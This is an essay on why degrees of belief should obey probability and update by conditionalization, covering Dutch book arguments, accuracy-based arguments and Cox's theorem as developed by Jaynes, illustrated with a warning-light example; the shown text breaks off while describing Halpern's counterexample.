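# Why update by Bayes' rule? Dutch books, Cox's theorem and Jaynes

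## Degrees of belief, the rules of probability and updating

Bayesian epistemology is the branch of philosophy that studies the rules that degrees of belief ought to follow. A credence is a degree of belief in a proposition, expressed as a number from 0 to 1. A person with a credence of 0.8 in rain tomorrow is 80% confident that it will rain. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayesian Epistemology*, most Bayesians accept two core norms. Credences at any one time should obey the rules of probability, and they should change by conditionalization when evidence arrives. This means that a person's new credence in a proposition should equal the credence they previously had in it on the supposition of the evidence. Bayesian epistemology is named after Thomas Bayes, whose 1763 essay in statistics contained both ideas.

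One of the two best-known families of argument for following these norms is based on betting. In "Truth and Probability", written in 1926 and published in 1931, after his death, Frank Ramsey defined probability as degree of belief and remarked in passing that a bettor could exploit anyone whose degrees of belief broke the probability rules. Bruno de Finetti defined subjective probability in a similar way in lectures in Paris in 1935, which he published in 1937, as Galavotti recounts in *The notion of subjective probability*. David Lewis and Paul Teller extended the betting argument from credences at one time to changes of credence. Teller published the extended argument in 1973, and Lewis's own text followed in 1999.

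The other family of arguments doesn't use bets. In 1946 Richard Cox, a physicist at Johns Hopkins, published an article that used Boolean algebra, the algebra of "and", "or" and "not", to derive the rules of probability from axioms, as he recalled in *The Algebra of Probable Inference* (1961). According to Van Horn's (2003) summary of the result, any system for reasoning about plausibility that meets a handful of intuitively appealing requirements has the same structure as probability theory. E. T. Jaynes, also a physicist, made Cox's result the foundation of *Probability Theory: The Logic of Science*. He died in 1998 with the book unfinished, having asked a colleague to complete it (*Editor's foreword*, 2012 online edition), and it was published in 2003.

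### The probability rules

Suppose an operator is watching a machine that may have a fault. The machine has a warning light, which is imperfect: it sometimes stays dark when there is a fault and sometimes comes on when there is none. Let A be the proposition that the machine is faulty and E the proposition that the light comes on. Before looking at the light, the operator has these credences:

| | Light on (E) | Light off (not E) | Total |
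|---|---|---|---|
| Faulty (A) | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.4 |
| Not faulty (not A) | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.6 |
| Total | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |

Exactly one of the four possibilities in the inner cells must be true. Adding their credences gives the totals. The machine can be faulty with the light on or faulty with the light off, so the credence in a fault is 0.3 + 0.1 = 0.4.

The table satisfies the three probability rules:

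1. No credence is below 0.
2. A certain truth has credence 1.
3. If two propositions cannot both be true, the credence that one or the other is true equals the sum of the credences in each.

Credences that satisfy all three rules are called coherent. The rules imply that the credences in A and in not-A must add up to 1, because the machine is certainly either faulty or not, and cannot be both. An operator with credence 0.4 in a fault and 0.7 in no fault has broken the rules, even if each number looks reasonable alone.

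The second rule can be more demanding than it looks, depending on what counts as a "certain truth". The term may cover only the tautologies of propositional logic, such as "the light is on or it is not", or every logical truth, or every necessary truth. On the wider readings, a coherent person needs credence 1 even in theorems that nobody has yet proved, which philosophers call the problem of logical omniscience. A related problem is that a credence is a single real number with, in principle, endlessly many decimal places. No human being meets either standard. Bayesians commonly reply that the norms describe an ideal worth approaching, or that the idealization is a first step which later theories can relax. On either reply, the arguments for the norms apply primarily to ideal reasoners and only secondarily to people.

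### The fair price of a bet

A person's credence corresponds to something observable, the price at which she will bet. Suppose a ticket pays $1 if the machine is faulty and nothing otherwise. The operator's fair price for the ticket is the price at which she is willing either to buy it or to sell it. If her credence in a fault is 0.4, that price is 40 cents. If she buys at that price, she gains 60 cents when the machine is faulty and loses 40 cents when it is not. Weighted by her credences, the gain is 0.4 × 60 = 24 cents and the loss is 0.6 × 40 = 24 cents, so she expects to break even. If she sells, the gains and losses are swapped, and she again expects to break even.

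A ticket that pays a stake of S dollars has a fair price of q × S dollars, where q, the betting quotient, is the price as a fraction of the stake. De Finetti treated credences and betting quotients as the same thing.

Identifying degrees of belief with betting prices is open to doubt. A person may be very confident of something and still reasonably refuse to bet on it at a low price, because she hates the anxiety of having money at risk. One can instead claim only that, for someone who cares only about the money, a credence of 0.4 makes 40 cents an acceptable price for a bet that pays $1, or treat the link between credence and price as a further norm about how belief and action should fit together. Unlike the betting arguments, Cox's needs no such link, which is much of its appeal to people who think that rational belief should not depend on attitudes to gambling.

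### Conditional probability and Bayes' theorem

The conditional probability of A given E, written P(A given E), is P(A and E) divided by P(E), provided that P(E) is above 0. In the table, the probability of a fault given that the light is on is 0.3 / 0.5 = 0.6. This calculation ignores the right-hand column, where the light is off, and finds the share of the remaining 0.5 that belongs to a faulty machine. The probability of a fault given that the light is off is 0.1 / 0.5 = 0.2. The operator has both of these conditional credences before she looks, along with an unconditional credence of 0.4 in a fault. The 0.4 is midway between 0.2 and 0.6 because she thinks the light is equally likely to come on or stay off.

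Conditional probabilities also correspond to fair betting prices. Suppose a ticket pays $1 if the machine is faulty, but the bet is void and the buyer gets her money back if the light stays off. At a price of 60 cents, she gains 40 cents if the light comes on and the machine is faulty (credence 0.3), loses 60 cents if the light comes on and the machine is sound (credence 0.2), and otherwise breaks even. Her expected gain is 0.3 × 40 = 12 cents and her expected loss is 0.2 × 60 = 12 cents, so 60 cents is the fair price of the conditional bet. She can quote this price before she knows whether the light will come on.

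Some philosophers take the ratio to define the phrase "credence in A given E". Others think a person's credence in A on the supposition that E is a separate attitude, and that the ratio states how it should fit with her other credences.

Bayes' theorem turns a conditional probability around:

P(A given E) = P(E given A) × P(A) / P(E)

The theorem follows from the definition of conditional probability, by which P(E given A) × P(A) equals P(A and E). Dividing that by P(E) gives P(A given E). For the machine, P(E given A) is 0.3 / 0.4 = 0.75, so the operator expects the light to detect three out of four faults. The theorem then gives P(A given E) = 0.75 × 0.4 / 0.5 = 0.6, the same answer as the table.

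The theorem is useful when nobody has the full table. An engineer may know how often the light comes on when there is a fault (0.75), how often it comes on when there isn't (0.2 / 0.6, or 1/3), and how common faults are (0.4). The denominator is the probability that the light comes on, with or without a fault, which is 0.75 × 0.4 + 1/3 × 0.6 = 0.5. Odds make the effect of the evidence easier to see. The odds of a fault start at 0.4 to 0.6, or 2 to 3. The light is 2.25 times as likely to come on when there is a fault as when there isn't, so seeing it on multiplies the odds by 2.25. The result is 2/3 × 2.25 = 3/2, or odds of 3 to 2, which correspond to a credence of 0.6.

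The formula also explains why a surprising prediction supports a hypothesis more strongly when it comes true. When a hypothesis H logically implies the evidence E, P(E given H) is 1, so the updated credence in H is P(H) / P(E). A credence of 0.1 in H rises to 0.2 if E had credence 0.5, but to 0.8 if E had credence 0.125. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of the 1919 eclipse, when Eddington's expeditions observed the bending of starlight that general relativity implied. Physicists had not expected the result, and they took it as strong confirmation of Einstein's theory.

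### The theorem and the norm

The probabilities in Bayes' theorem all describe a person's opinions at a single moment. P(A given E) = 0.6 describes the operator's opinions before she looks at the light, and it would still describe them if she never looked. If she then looks and sees that the light is on, how confident should she be that the machine is faulty?

Under the norm of conditionalization, when she learns E and nothing more, her new credence in A should equal her old P(A given E), so it should move from 0.4 to 0.6. In the table, she sets to zero the two cells in which the light is off. The remaining cells, 0.3 and 0.2, add up to only 0.5, so she doubles them to 0.6 and 0.4. *Handout for Phil 4300*, a philosophy teaching handout, gives the example of a fan who has credence 0.03 that the Vikings will win the Super Bowl and 0.5 that they will win it given that they reach it. On learning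 only that they have reached it, the fan should raise the credence that they will win from 0.03 to 0.5.

Bayes' theorem doesn't require the operator to adopt her old conditional credence as her new credence. Suppose she sees the light and jumps to a credence of 0.9 in a fault. Her new table has 0.9 for a faulty machine with the light on, 0.1 for a sound machine with the light on, and zero elsewhere. These numbers satisfy all three probability rules, and Bayes' theorem holds among them, as it did among the old ones. If she has made a mistake, it lies in the relation between the two tables, which the probability rules don't cover because they apply to one table at a time. She can therefore accept the theorem and still ask why her old conditional credence should determine her new credence.

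An informal answer is that the light is on in both of the surviving cells, so learning that it is on does not favor either cell over the other. She thought the first cell one and a half times as likely as the second, and she has learned nothing that bears on that comparison, so she should still think so. Most people find this persuasive, but it assumes that she should keep her old ratio until evidence gives her reason to change it, which is what someone who doubts the norm doubts.

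The norm includes the words "and nothing more" because it applies to everything the operator has learned, taken together. If she sees the light come on and also notices a technician pressing the test button, she has learned more than E, and 0.6 is no longer the right figure.

Even with that proviso, philosophers still disagree about when conditionalization applies. It assumes that the agent becomes certain of her evidence. If glare on the panel leaves the operator only 80% sure that the light is on, she has not become certain of any proposition in the table. Richard Jeffrey's generalization then takes a weighted average of the two conditional credences, which gives 0.8 × 0.6 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.52. A harder case is Einstein's discovery in 1915 that general relativity implied an anomaly in Mercury's orbit that astronomers had known about for at least fifty years. He became more confident in the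 theory, and surely he was right to, but he had made no new observation. If credences should change *only* by conditioning on new evidence, his should not have changed. The case counts against that stronger "only" version of the norm, but not against the claim that people should condition on new evidence when they get it.

Yablo (2026), in *Fine-Grained Evidence*, challenges the norm even there. Conditionalization raises the credence in E to 1 and leaves all credences given E unchanged. Yablo holds that this is too rigid when a person, in learning that E is true, also changes her view of what makes it true. An operator who comes to think that a loose wire lit the lamp should not respond to the light as she had planned. A defender of conditionalization can reply that she has then learned something more specific than E and should condition on that, but the reply works only if her table already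 had a cell for loose wires.

### What a justification has to show

An argument for the Bayesian view must therefore show both that a person's credences at any one time should obey the probability rules and that she should change them by conditioning on what she learns. The first doesn't imply the second, as the operator's jump to 0.9 shows. In the betting literature, Ramsey and de Finetti supplied the argument for the rules, and Lewis and Teller supplied the argument for updating decades later. The distinction is easier to miss in Cox and Jaynes because their plausibilities are conditional on information from the start, which makes it hard to tell whether their arguments address changes in a person's information over time.

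Neither norm settles where to begin. The credences a person holds before a given piece of evidence arrives are her prior, and many priors are coherent. Here are the operator's credences beside those of two colleagues who also obey the probability rules and also update by conditioning:

| | A and E | A without E | E without A | Neither | Credence in A before | Credence in A after the light |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
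| Operator | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.6 |
| First colleague | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.2 |
| Second colleague | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

The first colleague starts with the same credence in a fault as the operator, sees the same light and becomes *less* worried, because he thinks the light comes on mostly when the machine has no fault. The second has spread her credence evenly over the four cells, so seeing the light doesn't change her credence in a fault. Ordinary induction also depends on the prior. After a hundred black ravens and no exceptions, some coherent priors make the next raven more likely to be black and others make it less likely.

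Subjective Bayesians accept this and hold that any coherent prior is permissible. Objective Bayesians want further constraints, traditionally a principle of indifference, under which a person spreads her credence evenly over certain possibilities unless she has a reason not to. The second colleague shows how much the resulting credences depend on the choice of possibilities. De Finetti was a subjective Bayesian and Jaynes an objective one, so although both were committed to the probability rules, they disagreed about what a reasoner should believe before seeing any evidence.

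## Dutch book arguments: avoiding bets that are sure to lose

The Dutch book argument for the probability rules has three premises:

1. A person's credences fix the prices at which she should be willing to buy or sell bets.
2. If her credences break the probability rules, there is a Dutch book against her: a set of bets, each fair by her own credences, that together lose her money whatever happens.
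3. It is irrational to have credences that expose one to a sure loss.

If all three are true, rational credences obey the probability rules. The Dutch book theorem, which is easy to prove, shows that the book exists. Philosophers disagree about the link between credences and prices and the step from a sure loss to irrationality.

### The theorem and its converse

Suppose the operator has a credence of 0.6 that the machine is faulty and 0.5 that it is not. A bookie sells her two tickets at her own prices, each paying $1 if its proposition is true. Her gains and losses, in cents, are:

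| | Machine faulty | Machine not faulty |
|---|---|---|
| Ticket on "faulty", bought for 60 | +40 | −60 |
| Ticket on "not faulty", bought for 50 | −50 | +50 |
| Total | −10 | −10 |

She pays $1.10 for two tickets that together are certain to return $1. The bookie doesn't need to know anything about the machine, only her credences. If her credences had added up to less than 1, he would have bought the tickets from her instead.

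The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dutch Book Arguments* shows, for each probability rule, how to construct bets that are sure to lose money for someone who breaks it. Someone with a credence of 0.9 in a certain truth will sell for 90 cents a ticket on which she must pay out $1. Someone with a credence below 0 will pay another person to take a ticket that can only cost her more. For the addition rule, suppose she has credence 0.2 that the pump has failed, 0.3 that the valve has failed and 0.4 that either has, and knows that they cannot both have failed. The bookie sells her the pump and valve tickets for 50 cents in all and buys the "pump or valve" ticket from her for 40 cents. Any payouts cancel, so she loses 10 cents whether or not a part has failed.

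The argument also needs a converse, because if coherent people were equally open to sure losses, the threat of a loss would be no reason to obey the rules. John Kemeny and R. Sherman Lehman independently proved in 1955 that no set of bets at coherent prices guarantees a loss. Each bet at a fair price has an expected value of zero, and for a coherent person the expected value of a set of bets is the sum of the expected values of the individual bets. The set therefore has an expected value of zero too, which would be impossible if it lost money in every case.

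The converse holds only under certain conditions on what counts as a certain truth and which bets are allowed. A person can give credence 1 to every tautology of propositional logic and still lose for sure by betting against "nothing is both red and green all over". Kemeny and Lehman also allowed only finitely many bets. Suppose someone spreads her credence evenly over a lottery with infinitely many numbers. Her credence in each number must be 0, so she will give away a ticket on every number, and she then owes $1 whichever number wins. De Finetti, a founder of the betting argument, nevertheless thought that such credences were permissible.

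De Finetti called credences incoherent if they are open to a Dutch book. By the Dutch book theorem and its converse, these are the same credences that break the probability rules. Ramsey gave the book much less weight. His main result in "Truth and Probability" is that anyone whose preferences obey certain axioms can be represented as having credences that obey the probability rules. He then observed that the choices of a person who broke the rules would depend on the wording of her options, which he called absurd. He added only afterwards that a "cunning bettor" could make a book against her.

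### Refusing to bet, sure gains and packages of bets

The operator can keep her money by declining to bet, and she may never meet a clever bookie. Frank Jackson and Robert Pargetter replied in 1976 by imagining that she must post prices and that an opponent then decides the stakes and which side of each bet she takes. If he wants her money, she would be foolish to post incoherent prices.

Even under these conditions, the best price to post may not match the most reasonable credence. Suppose she must post a price on a mathematical statement she knows is either necessarily true or necessarily false, and her evidence is evenly balanced. If she posts 50 cents, she faces a sure loss, because an opponent who knows the answer will buy if the statement is true and sell if it is false. She would do better to post $0 or $1, which might be right. A credence near 0.5 still seems the sensible response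 to her evidence. The forced bet therefore supports a rule about posting prices, but a rule about belief needs further argument.

Alan Hájek raised a different problem, which is that incoherent prices always allow a sure gain as well as a sure loss, since reversing the bets reverses the result. If the bookie in the first example had bought both tickets from the operator instead of selling them to her, the operator would have collected $1.10 and paid out $1. Hájek used the name "Czech Book Argument" for the parallel argument that people *ought* to break the probability rules because doing so allows a sure gain.

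He avoids this problem by supposing that people accept favorable bets as well as fair ones. A coherent operator with credences of 0.4 and 0.6 will then buy the "faulty" ticket for 30 cents and the "not faulty" ticket for 50, and so make a sure 20 cents. Everyone can make sure gains on this assumption, but only an incoherent person will accept a set of bets that is sure to lose, which restores the asymmetry the argument needs. The argument still doesn't show that an incoherent person will lose money, because they might meet only generous bookies.

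A Dutch book also works only if a person who would accept each bet on its own will accept them all together. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a man with $4 who needs $2 for the bus. He might risk $2 on either of two bets but refuse to take both, because losing both would mean walking home. A common response is to state the payoffs in utility, a measure of how much he values each outcome, so that a unit is worth the same to him however much he already has. But a bookie can't hand over utility, so the book becomes a theoretical test of the man's valuations rather than a practical way to take his money.

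Brian Hedden objects to the link between credences and prices. The fair price of a ticket depends on two credences, that it wins and that it loses. The usual calculation assumes that these add up to 1, but the incoherent operator's credences are 0.6 for "faulty" and 0.5 for "not faulty". If she buys the "faulty" ticket for 60 cents, then by her own credences her expected gain is 0.6 × 40 = 24 cents and her expected loss is 0.5 × 60 = 30 cents, so she should refuse. She expects to break even at about 54.5 cents for the "faulty" ticket and about 45.5 cents for the "not faulty" ticket. These prices add up to $1, so the bookie has no Dutch book against her. To get the 60-cent price, we must assume that her price depends only on her credence in "faulty", and that assumption already includes part of what the argument was meant to prove.

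### The book as a sign of inconsistency

Many defenders reply that the argument isn't about money. On Brian Skyrms's reading of Ramsey, the Dutch book illustrates a logical fault. A ticket on "faulty" and a ticket on "not faulty" together guarantee a dollar. The operator values the dollar at $1 and the pair of tickets at $1.10, so she has put two values on the same thing. Brad Armendt calls this "divided-mind" inconsistency. Her valuations conflict whether or not she ever bets, and whether or not the bookie would have let her win.

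This explanation fits the operator well, but it does not fit every breach of the rules. Susan Vineberg pointed out that someone who has not heard that Fermat's Last Theorem has been proved may be less than certain of it without giving it two different values. A person who had the same confidence in every proposition would also be incoherent without valuing one option in two ways. Calling a breach of the addition rule inconsistent again requires assuming that two bets together are worth the sum of their separate values.

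Christensen (2001), in *Preference-Based Arguments for Probabilism*, tries to locate the fault in the beliefs themselves. He denies that a credence is just a disposition to bet. Confidence that an intruder is in the house explains fear as well as choices, and a being with no preferences could still find some things more likely than others. In his version, credences justify regarding certain bets as fair, whether or not the person does so. He then considers a "simple agent", who cares only about money and values every dollar equally. The bus-fare problem cannot arise for such an agent, so bets that are fair singly should be fair together. Christensen concludes that if the agent's credences justify a set of bets that is bound to lose, something is wrong with the credences, and that the same fault is present in people who have those credences but more complicated values.

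Patrick Maher challenged the principle that if someone's credences justify each of several bets, they also justify making all of them together. If someone has credence 1/3 in a proposition and 1/3 in its negation, her credences justify selling a $1 ticket on each for about 33 cents, but selling both loses about 33 cents for sure. Maher asked why her credences should justify selling both, unless one already assumes that credences add up as the probability rules require. Christensen answered that the principle is plausible even to people with no opinion about the addition rule, because it requires only that beliefs fit together in *some* way.

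That answer is reasonable, but a simple agent's bets depend on her preferences as well as her credences, so a losing set of bets need not mean that the credences alone are at fault. The argument still shows that if someone uses her credences to value bets in the standard way, and values a set of bets at the sum of their individual values, then incoherent credences give her conflicting valuations. This is a defect in credences that guide action. Showing that it is also a defect in beliefs considered apart from action requires assumptions beyond the theorem.

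### Lewis's book for updating

The argument for conditionalization uses bets made at different times. *Why conditionalize?* (Lewis, 1999) presents this argument, which philosophers now call the diachronic Dutch book. Lewis recalled in an introduction that he wrote the paper in 1972 as a course handout, believing the argument was already well known. When he couldn't find it in print, he reconstructed it, and Teller published it with Lewis's permission.

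With the operator's original table, conditionalizing would take her credence in a fault from 0.4 to 0.6 if the light came on. Suppose she plans to stay at 0.4 instead. Before she looks, the bookie sells her three bets, each at her fair price:

- For 30 cents, a ticket that pays $1 if the light comes on and the machine is faulty. Her credence in this is 0.3.
- For 30 cents, a ticket that pays 60 cents if the light stays off. Her credence in this is 0.5.
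- For 10 cents, a ticket that pays 20 cents if the light comes on. Her credence in this is also 0.5.

If the light comes on, the first ticket becomes a plain $1 bet on a fault. Her credence in a fault is still 0.4, so she is willing to sell such a bet to the bookie for 40 cents. In cents, the results are:

| | Light on, faulty | Light on, not faulty | Light off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Price of the three bets | −70 | −70 | −70 |
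| Payout if light on and faulty | +100 | 0 | 0 |
| Payout if light off | 0 | 0 | +60 |
| Payout if light on | +20 | +20 | 0 |
| Sale for 40 after the light comes on | −60 | +40 | none |
| Total | −10 | −10 | −10 |

Together, the two 30-cent tickets are equivalent to a 60-cent bet on a fault, conditional on the light coming on. If the light comes on, she sells this bet back for 40 cents and loses 20 cents. The 10-cent ticket spreads this loss so that she loses 10 cents in every case. If she planned to raise her probability above 0.6 instead, the bookie would reverse all the bets.

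Skyrms proved the converse, that someone who plans to conditionalize is not open to such a Dutch book. Armendt constructed a similar book against anyone who plans to update other than by Jeffrey's rule, which generalizes conditionalization to uncertain evidence.

### Plans and possible evidence

Bas van Fraassen pointed out that the bookie needs to know in advance how the operator will respond. Suppose he expects her to stay at 0.4 and sells her the three bets, but when the light comes on she jumps to 0.9. If he buys the bet on a fault at her new price of 90 cents, she ends up 40 cents ahead. If he doesn't, she wins or loses 50 cents depending on whether the machine is faulty. She has violated conditionalization, but he had no strategy that guaranteed him a profit.

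The bookie can sometimes exploit the operator even if she isn't certain she will follow her plan. If she assigns a definite probability to departing from conditionalization in a particular way, he can sometimes add a side bet that he wins if she doesn't depart in that way. But the argument doesn't require her to have such a probability. It is therefore an argument against adopting an updating rule other than conditionalization in advance, and it doesn't apply to someone who had no rule, or who had a good one and then ignored it.

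The Dutch book also requires that the operator will learn exactly one of several propositions that cannot be true together, such as "light on" and "light off". Dmitri Gallow showed that people who conditionalize can face a Dutch book if the possible pieces of evidence overlap. Suppose exactly one of the pump, the valve and the motor has failed, and the operator has credence 1/3 in each. A technician will tell her either "it's the pump or the valve" or "it's the valve or the motor". If she conditions on just those words, her credence in the valve will rise to 1/2 whichever report she gets. The bookie buys a $1 ticket on the valve from her for about 33 cents now and sells one back to her for 50 cents later, so she is sure to lose about 17 cents.

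An obvious repair is for her to condition on the fact that the technician *chose* that report, since he can give only one of the two. This fits the requirement that she use everything she has learned. It also means that the norm must include a description of what she might have learned instead, which its usual statement leaves out.

### Reflection

Diachronic Dutch books can also be made against people who violate van Fraassen's principle of Reflection, which many philosophers reject. Reflection requires a person to trust her own future credences. Her present credence in a proposition, on the supposition that she will later have credence r in it, should be r. In the machine example, an operator who plans to conditionalize satisfies this. She will have credence 0.6 in a fault exactly when the light comes on, and her present credence in a fault, given that the light comes on, is already 0.6.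 The operator who plans to stay at 0.4 violates Reflection, and van Fraassen's book against her uses the same bets as Lewis's.

A person clearly should violate Reflection in some cases. Christensen imagined someone who has just taken a drug that will make him believe, an hour from now, that he can fly. If his credence that he can fly is 0.01 now and he is sure it will be 0.99 in an hour, the bookie can buy a ticket from him that pays $1 if he can fly, for 1 cent, and sell it back later for 99. He is certain to lose 98 cents. To satisfy Reflection, he would have to believe now that he can fly, which would be much worse than losing the money. *Diachronic Rationality* (Maher 1992) describes someone who might become sure, after ten drinks, that she can drive safely. William Talbott's example involves no drug. A person who is nearly certain that she ate spaghetti last night knows that in a year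 she will have forgotten, and will have a credence of only about 0.1.

Exposure to a sure loss over time therefore doesn't prove irrationality, and a defender of Lewis's argument has to explain why his Dutch book is different. Christopher Hitchcock proposed checking whether the bookie needs information that the bettor lacks. That may help with the spaghetti case, but not with the drug case, where the man knows the drug's effects in advance. Mahtani (2015), in *Dutch Books, Coherence, and Logical Consistency*, proposes a stricter test, under which a person is incoherent only if she would accept as fair a set of bets that would lose under any interpretation of the claims involved. This test preserves the argument for the probability rules and blocks the one for Reflection, but it leaves open whether there is a good Dutch book argument for conditionalization.

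A more promising difference is that the operator endorses her plan, while the man who took the drug only predicts what will happen to him. She now plans to stay at 0.4, which conflicts with her present view that a fault would then be 60% likely. If she merely expected to be too tired to take in the light, the same bets would be available, but nothing would be wrong with her current credences. On this reading, Lewis's argument does identify a flaw, which is a mismatch between a person's current credences and the updating rule she currently approves.

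### Accuracy instead of bets

A newer family of arguments replaces money with accuracy, meaning closeness to the truth. In 1998 James Joyce argued that for any incoherent credences there are coherent ones that are closer to the truth, whatever the truth is. A common measure of inaccuracy is the sum of the squared differences between credences and truth values, with 1 for true and 0 for false. For credences of 0.6 in "faulty" and 0.5 in "not faulty", the inaccuracy is 0.4² + 0.5² = 0.41 if the machine is faulty and 0.6² + 0.5² = 0.61 if it is not. For the coherent credences 0.55 and 0.45, it is 0.405 and 0.605, lower in both cases.

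This avoids the objections about refusing bets and valuing money, but it depends heavily on the measure. With plain distances instead of squared ones, any change to the pair of credences that improves accuracy if the machine is faulty reduces it by the same amount if it is not, so no pair is better than another in both cases. Defenders reject plain distances because they reward exaggeration. Someone with credence 0.6 in a fault would expect to score better by adopting a credence of 1. Defenders therefore require a measure on which every coherent person expects her own credences to do best. A critic can object that this requirement favors coherent credences from the start.

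Hilary Greaves and David Wallace showed in 2006 that conditionalizing is the updating plan with the best expected accuracy. The operator can check this with her table and the squared measure. If she plans to stay at 0.4 when the light comes on, that case adds 0.3 × 0.6² + 0.2 × 0.4² = 0.14 to the expected inaccuracy of her credence in a fault. If she plans to move to 0.6, it adds 0.3 × 0.4² + 0.2 × 0.6² = 0.12.

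R. A. Briggs and Richard Pettigrew strengthened the result in 2020 by removing the appeal to expectation. They add the inaccuracy of a person's prior to that of the credences she will have after the evidence. If her plan departs from conditionalization, some other prior and plan together have a lower total in every possible case. One such alternative for the operator moves a little credence between the two light-on cells, to 0.235 for "faulty" and 0.265 for "not faulty", and conditionalizes, so that she would go to 0.47 if the light came on. Squared distances over all four cells, before and after she looks, give these totals:

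| | Light on, faulty | Light on, not faulty | Light off, faulty | Light off, not faulty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original prior, plan to stay at 0.4 | 1.420 | 1.220 | 2.380 | 0.580 |
| Altered prior, plan to conditionalize | 1.387 | 1.207 | 2.375 | 0.575 |

The accuracy arguments also apply only to plans. Suppose the operator plans to move to 0.6, but jumps to 0.9 when she sees the light. Her plan was best according to her earlier credences, but 0.9 has the best expected accuracy according to her new ones, and neither theorem gives her a reason to prefer the earlier assessment. To criticize the jump itself, a Bayesian needs another principle: people should carry out the updating plans they had good reason to adopt, unless they learn something those plans did not allow for.

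## Cox's theorem and Jaynes's logic of science

Cox and Jaynes suppose only that a reasoner assigns each proposition a plausibility, a number that measures how credible it is on given information. They then work out what rules these numbers must follow if the reasoner is to be consistent. They do not start from bets or accuracy, or assume at the outset that plausibilities are probabilities.

### The robot and its three demands

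Jaynes begins *Probability Theory* with a policeman who sees a masked man climb out of a jewelry store's broken window with a bag of jewelry. The policeman concludes at once that the man is dishonest, although he can't deduce it, since the man might own the store and be on his way home from a masquerade party. The inference also depends on experience. If policemen saw such scenes every night and the man always turned out to be innocent, they would learn to ignore them.

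Jaynes wanted exact rules for inferences like this. To keep human psychology out of the discussion, he imagined building a robot that reasons about propositions that are definitely true or false, and he made three demands on it:

1. **Real numbers.** The robot represents each plausibility by a single real number. Jaynes thought the hardware practically forced this, since the robot must store plausibilities as some physical quantity, such as a voltage.
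2. **Common sense.** Its reasoning agrees qualitatively with ours. If B becomes more plausible, for example, and A is as plausible as before on the supposition of B, then "A and B" should become more plausible too.
3. **Consistency.** If the robot can reach a conclusion in two ways, both must give the same answer. It uses all its relevant information, and it gives equal plausibilities in equivalent states of knowledge.

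De Finetti's betting argument derives the probability rules with less work, but Jaynes explained in an appendix why he didn't use it. Velupillai (2015), in *de Finetti's theory of probability and its Jaynesian critique*, a defense of de Finetti, classes his reasons as aesthetic, strategic and pragmatic. Jaynes thought it inelegant to base logic on the expectation of profit. He also thought that a focus on betting preferences leads to studying the opinions people happen to have, which is psychology, instead of the opinions their information warrants. Finally, he argued that rules which avoided sure losses but allowed two correct calculations to disagree would be useless for inference. This last argument is weaker than it looks, because someone whose calculations gave two answers would put two prices on the same bet and so be open to a Dutch book.

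### Deriving the rules

Let X be the robot's background information. To judge "A and B", the robot can first judge B, and then judge A on the supposition that B is true. If B is false, the conjunction is false whatever the robot thinks of A, so Jaynes took these two numbers to be enough:

(A and B given X) = F[(A given B and X), (B given X)]

F is an unknown function, assumed to be continuous and to increase strictly with each input.

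The separate plausibilities of A and B are not enough to determine the plausibility of "A and B". If heads and tails are equally plausible on a single coin toss, "heads and heads" and "heads and tails" have the same inputs, but the first is as plausible as heads and the second is impossible. In his 2003 guide to the theorem, Van Horn finds that four combinations of inputs pass such tests. He concedes there is no compelling reason to choose Jaynes's combination, though it is the simplest and nobody seems to have disputed it.

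Consistency now restricts F. Take three propositions A, B and C. Let z be the plausibility of C, y that of B given C, and x that of A given both B and C. The robot can combine B with C first, which gives F(y, z), and then bring in A. Or it can combine A with B first, on the supposition of C, which gives F(x, y), and then bring in C. Both routes lead to "A and B and C", so they must agree:

F(x, F(y, z)) = F(F(x, y), z)

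Multiplication satisfies this equation, since both sides equal xyz. Addition does too, and a robot that stored the logarithms of probabilities would indeed add them. The mathematician János Aczél proved that every continuous, strictly increasing solution is multiplication on some other scale. There is an order-preserving rescaling w for which

w(A and B given X) = w(A given B and X) × w(B given X)

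This is the product rule. On the new scale, a certain truth has the value 1, because joining it to A leaves A's plausibility unchanged. An impossibility has the value 0.

The theorem needs F to increase *strictly*. A robot that gave "A and B" the smaller of its two inputs would get the same answer from both groupings, but no rescaling turns "the smaller of" into multiplication. For this robot, raising one input would not always make the conjunction more plausible. Most people think it should, but Van Horn notes that some do not.

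Jaynes and Cox assume that the plausibility of "not A" is a decreasing function S of the plausibility of A. Negating A twice gives back A, so S(S(x)) = x. A proposition is as plausible as its negation at exactly one value. Raising w to a suitable power gives a new scale, p, on which that value is 1/2 and the product rule still holds.

The robot can now calculate "B without A" in two ways. Let y be p(B) and x be p(A and B). It can start from B and suppose that A is false, which gives y × S(x/y). Or it can start from "not both A and B", which has the value S(x). That is true either because B is false or because B is true without A. The first case takes up S(y)/S(x) of the total, and negating this gives the other. Therefore

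y × S(x/y) = S(x) × S(S(y)/S(x))

This, together with S(S(x)) = x and the fixed value of 1/2, leaves only one continuous solution, S(x) = 1 − x. In the operator's table, if B is "the light is on", then y = 0.5 and x = 0.3. The first calculation gives 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.2 and the second gives 0.7 × (1 − 0.5/0.7) = 0.2, which is her credence that the machine is sound and the light is on.

The addition rule for incompatible propositions follows from writing "A or B" as "not (not A and not B)". The rescaled plausibilities are therefore coherent given any fixed body of information.

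### New information and changes of mind

Dividing both sides of the product rule by p(B given X) gives the ratio formula for conditional probability. This formula does not involve time, so deriving conditionalization from it also requires assuming that learning B changes a person's information from X to "X and B", and that she keeps using the same plausibility function.

Jaynes's requirement that equivalent states of knowledge get equal plausibilities supplies the addition. Before she looks, the operator gives a fault a plausibility of 0.6 on her background information plus "the light is on". Once she sees that the light is on, she has exactly that information, so her plausibility must be 0.6 and can't jump to 0.9. Costa (2025), in *From Hume to Jaynes*, similarly calls Bayes' theorem a consistency condition on updating.

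This argument depends on Jaynes's objectivism, the view that information alone determines plausibility, which many Bayesians reject. A subjective Bayesian, who permits any coherent prior, needs a further reason why the operator must agree with her earlier self, and Cox's equations do not provide one.

### Halpern's counterexample

The derivation has a gap, which the computer scientist Joseph Halpern exposed with a set of 12 points. In *A Counterexample to Theorems of Cox and Fine* (Halpern 1999), he arranges the points in four groups of three and gives each point a weight. The plausibility that the true point lies in one set, given that it lies in a second set, is the ordinary ratio of weights, with one exception. When the second set contains all three points of group 4, he moves a tiny amount d from the weight of that group's first point to the weight of its second.

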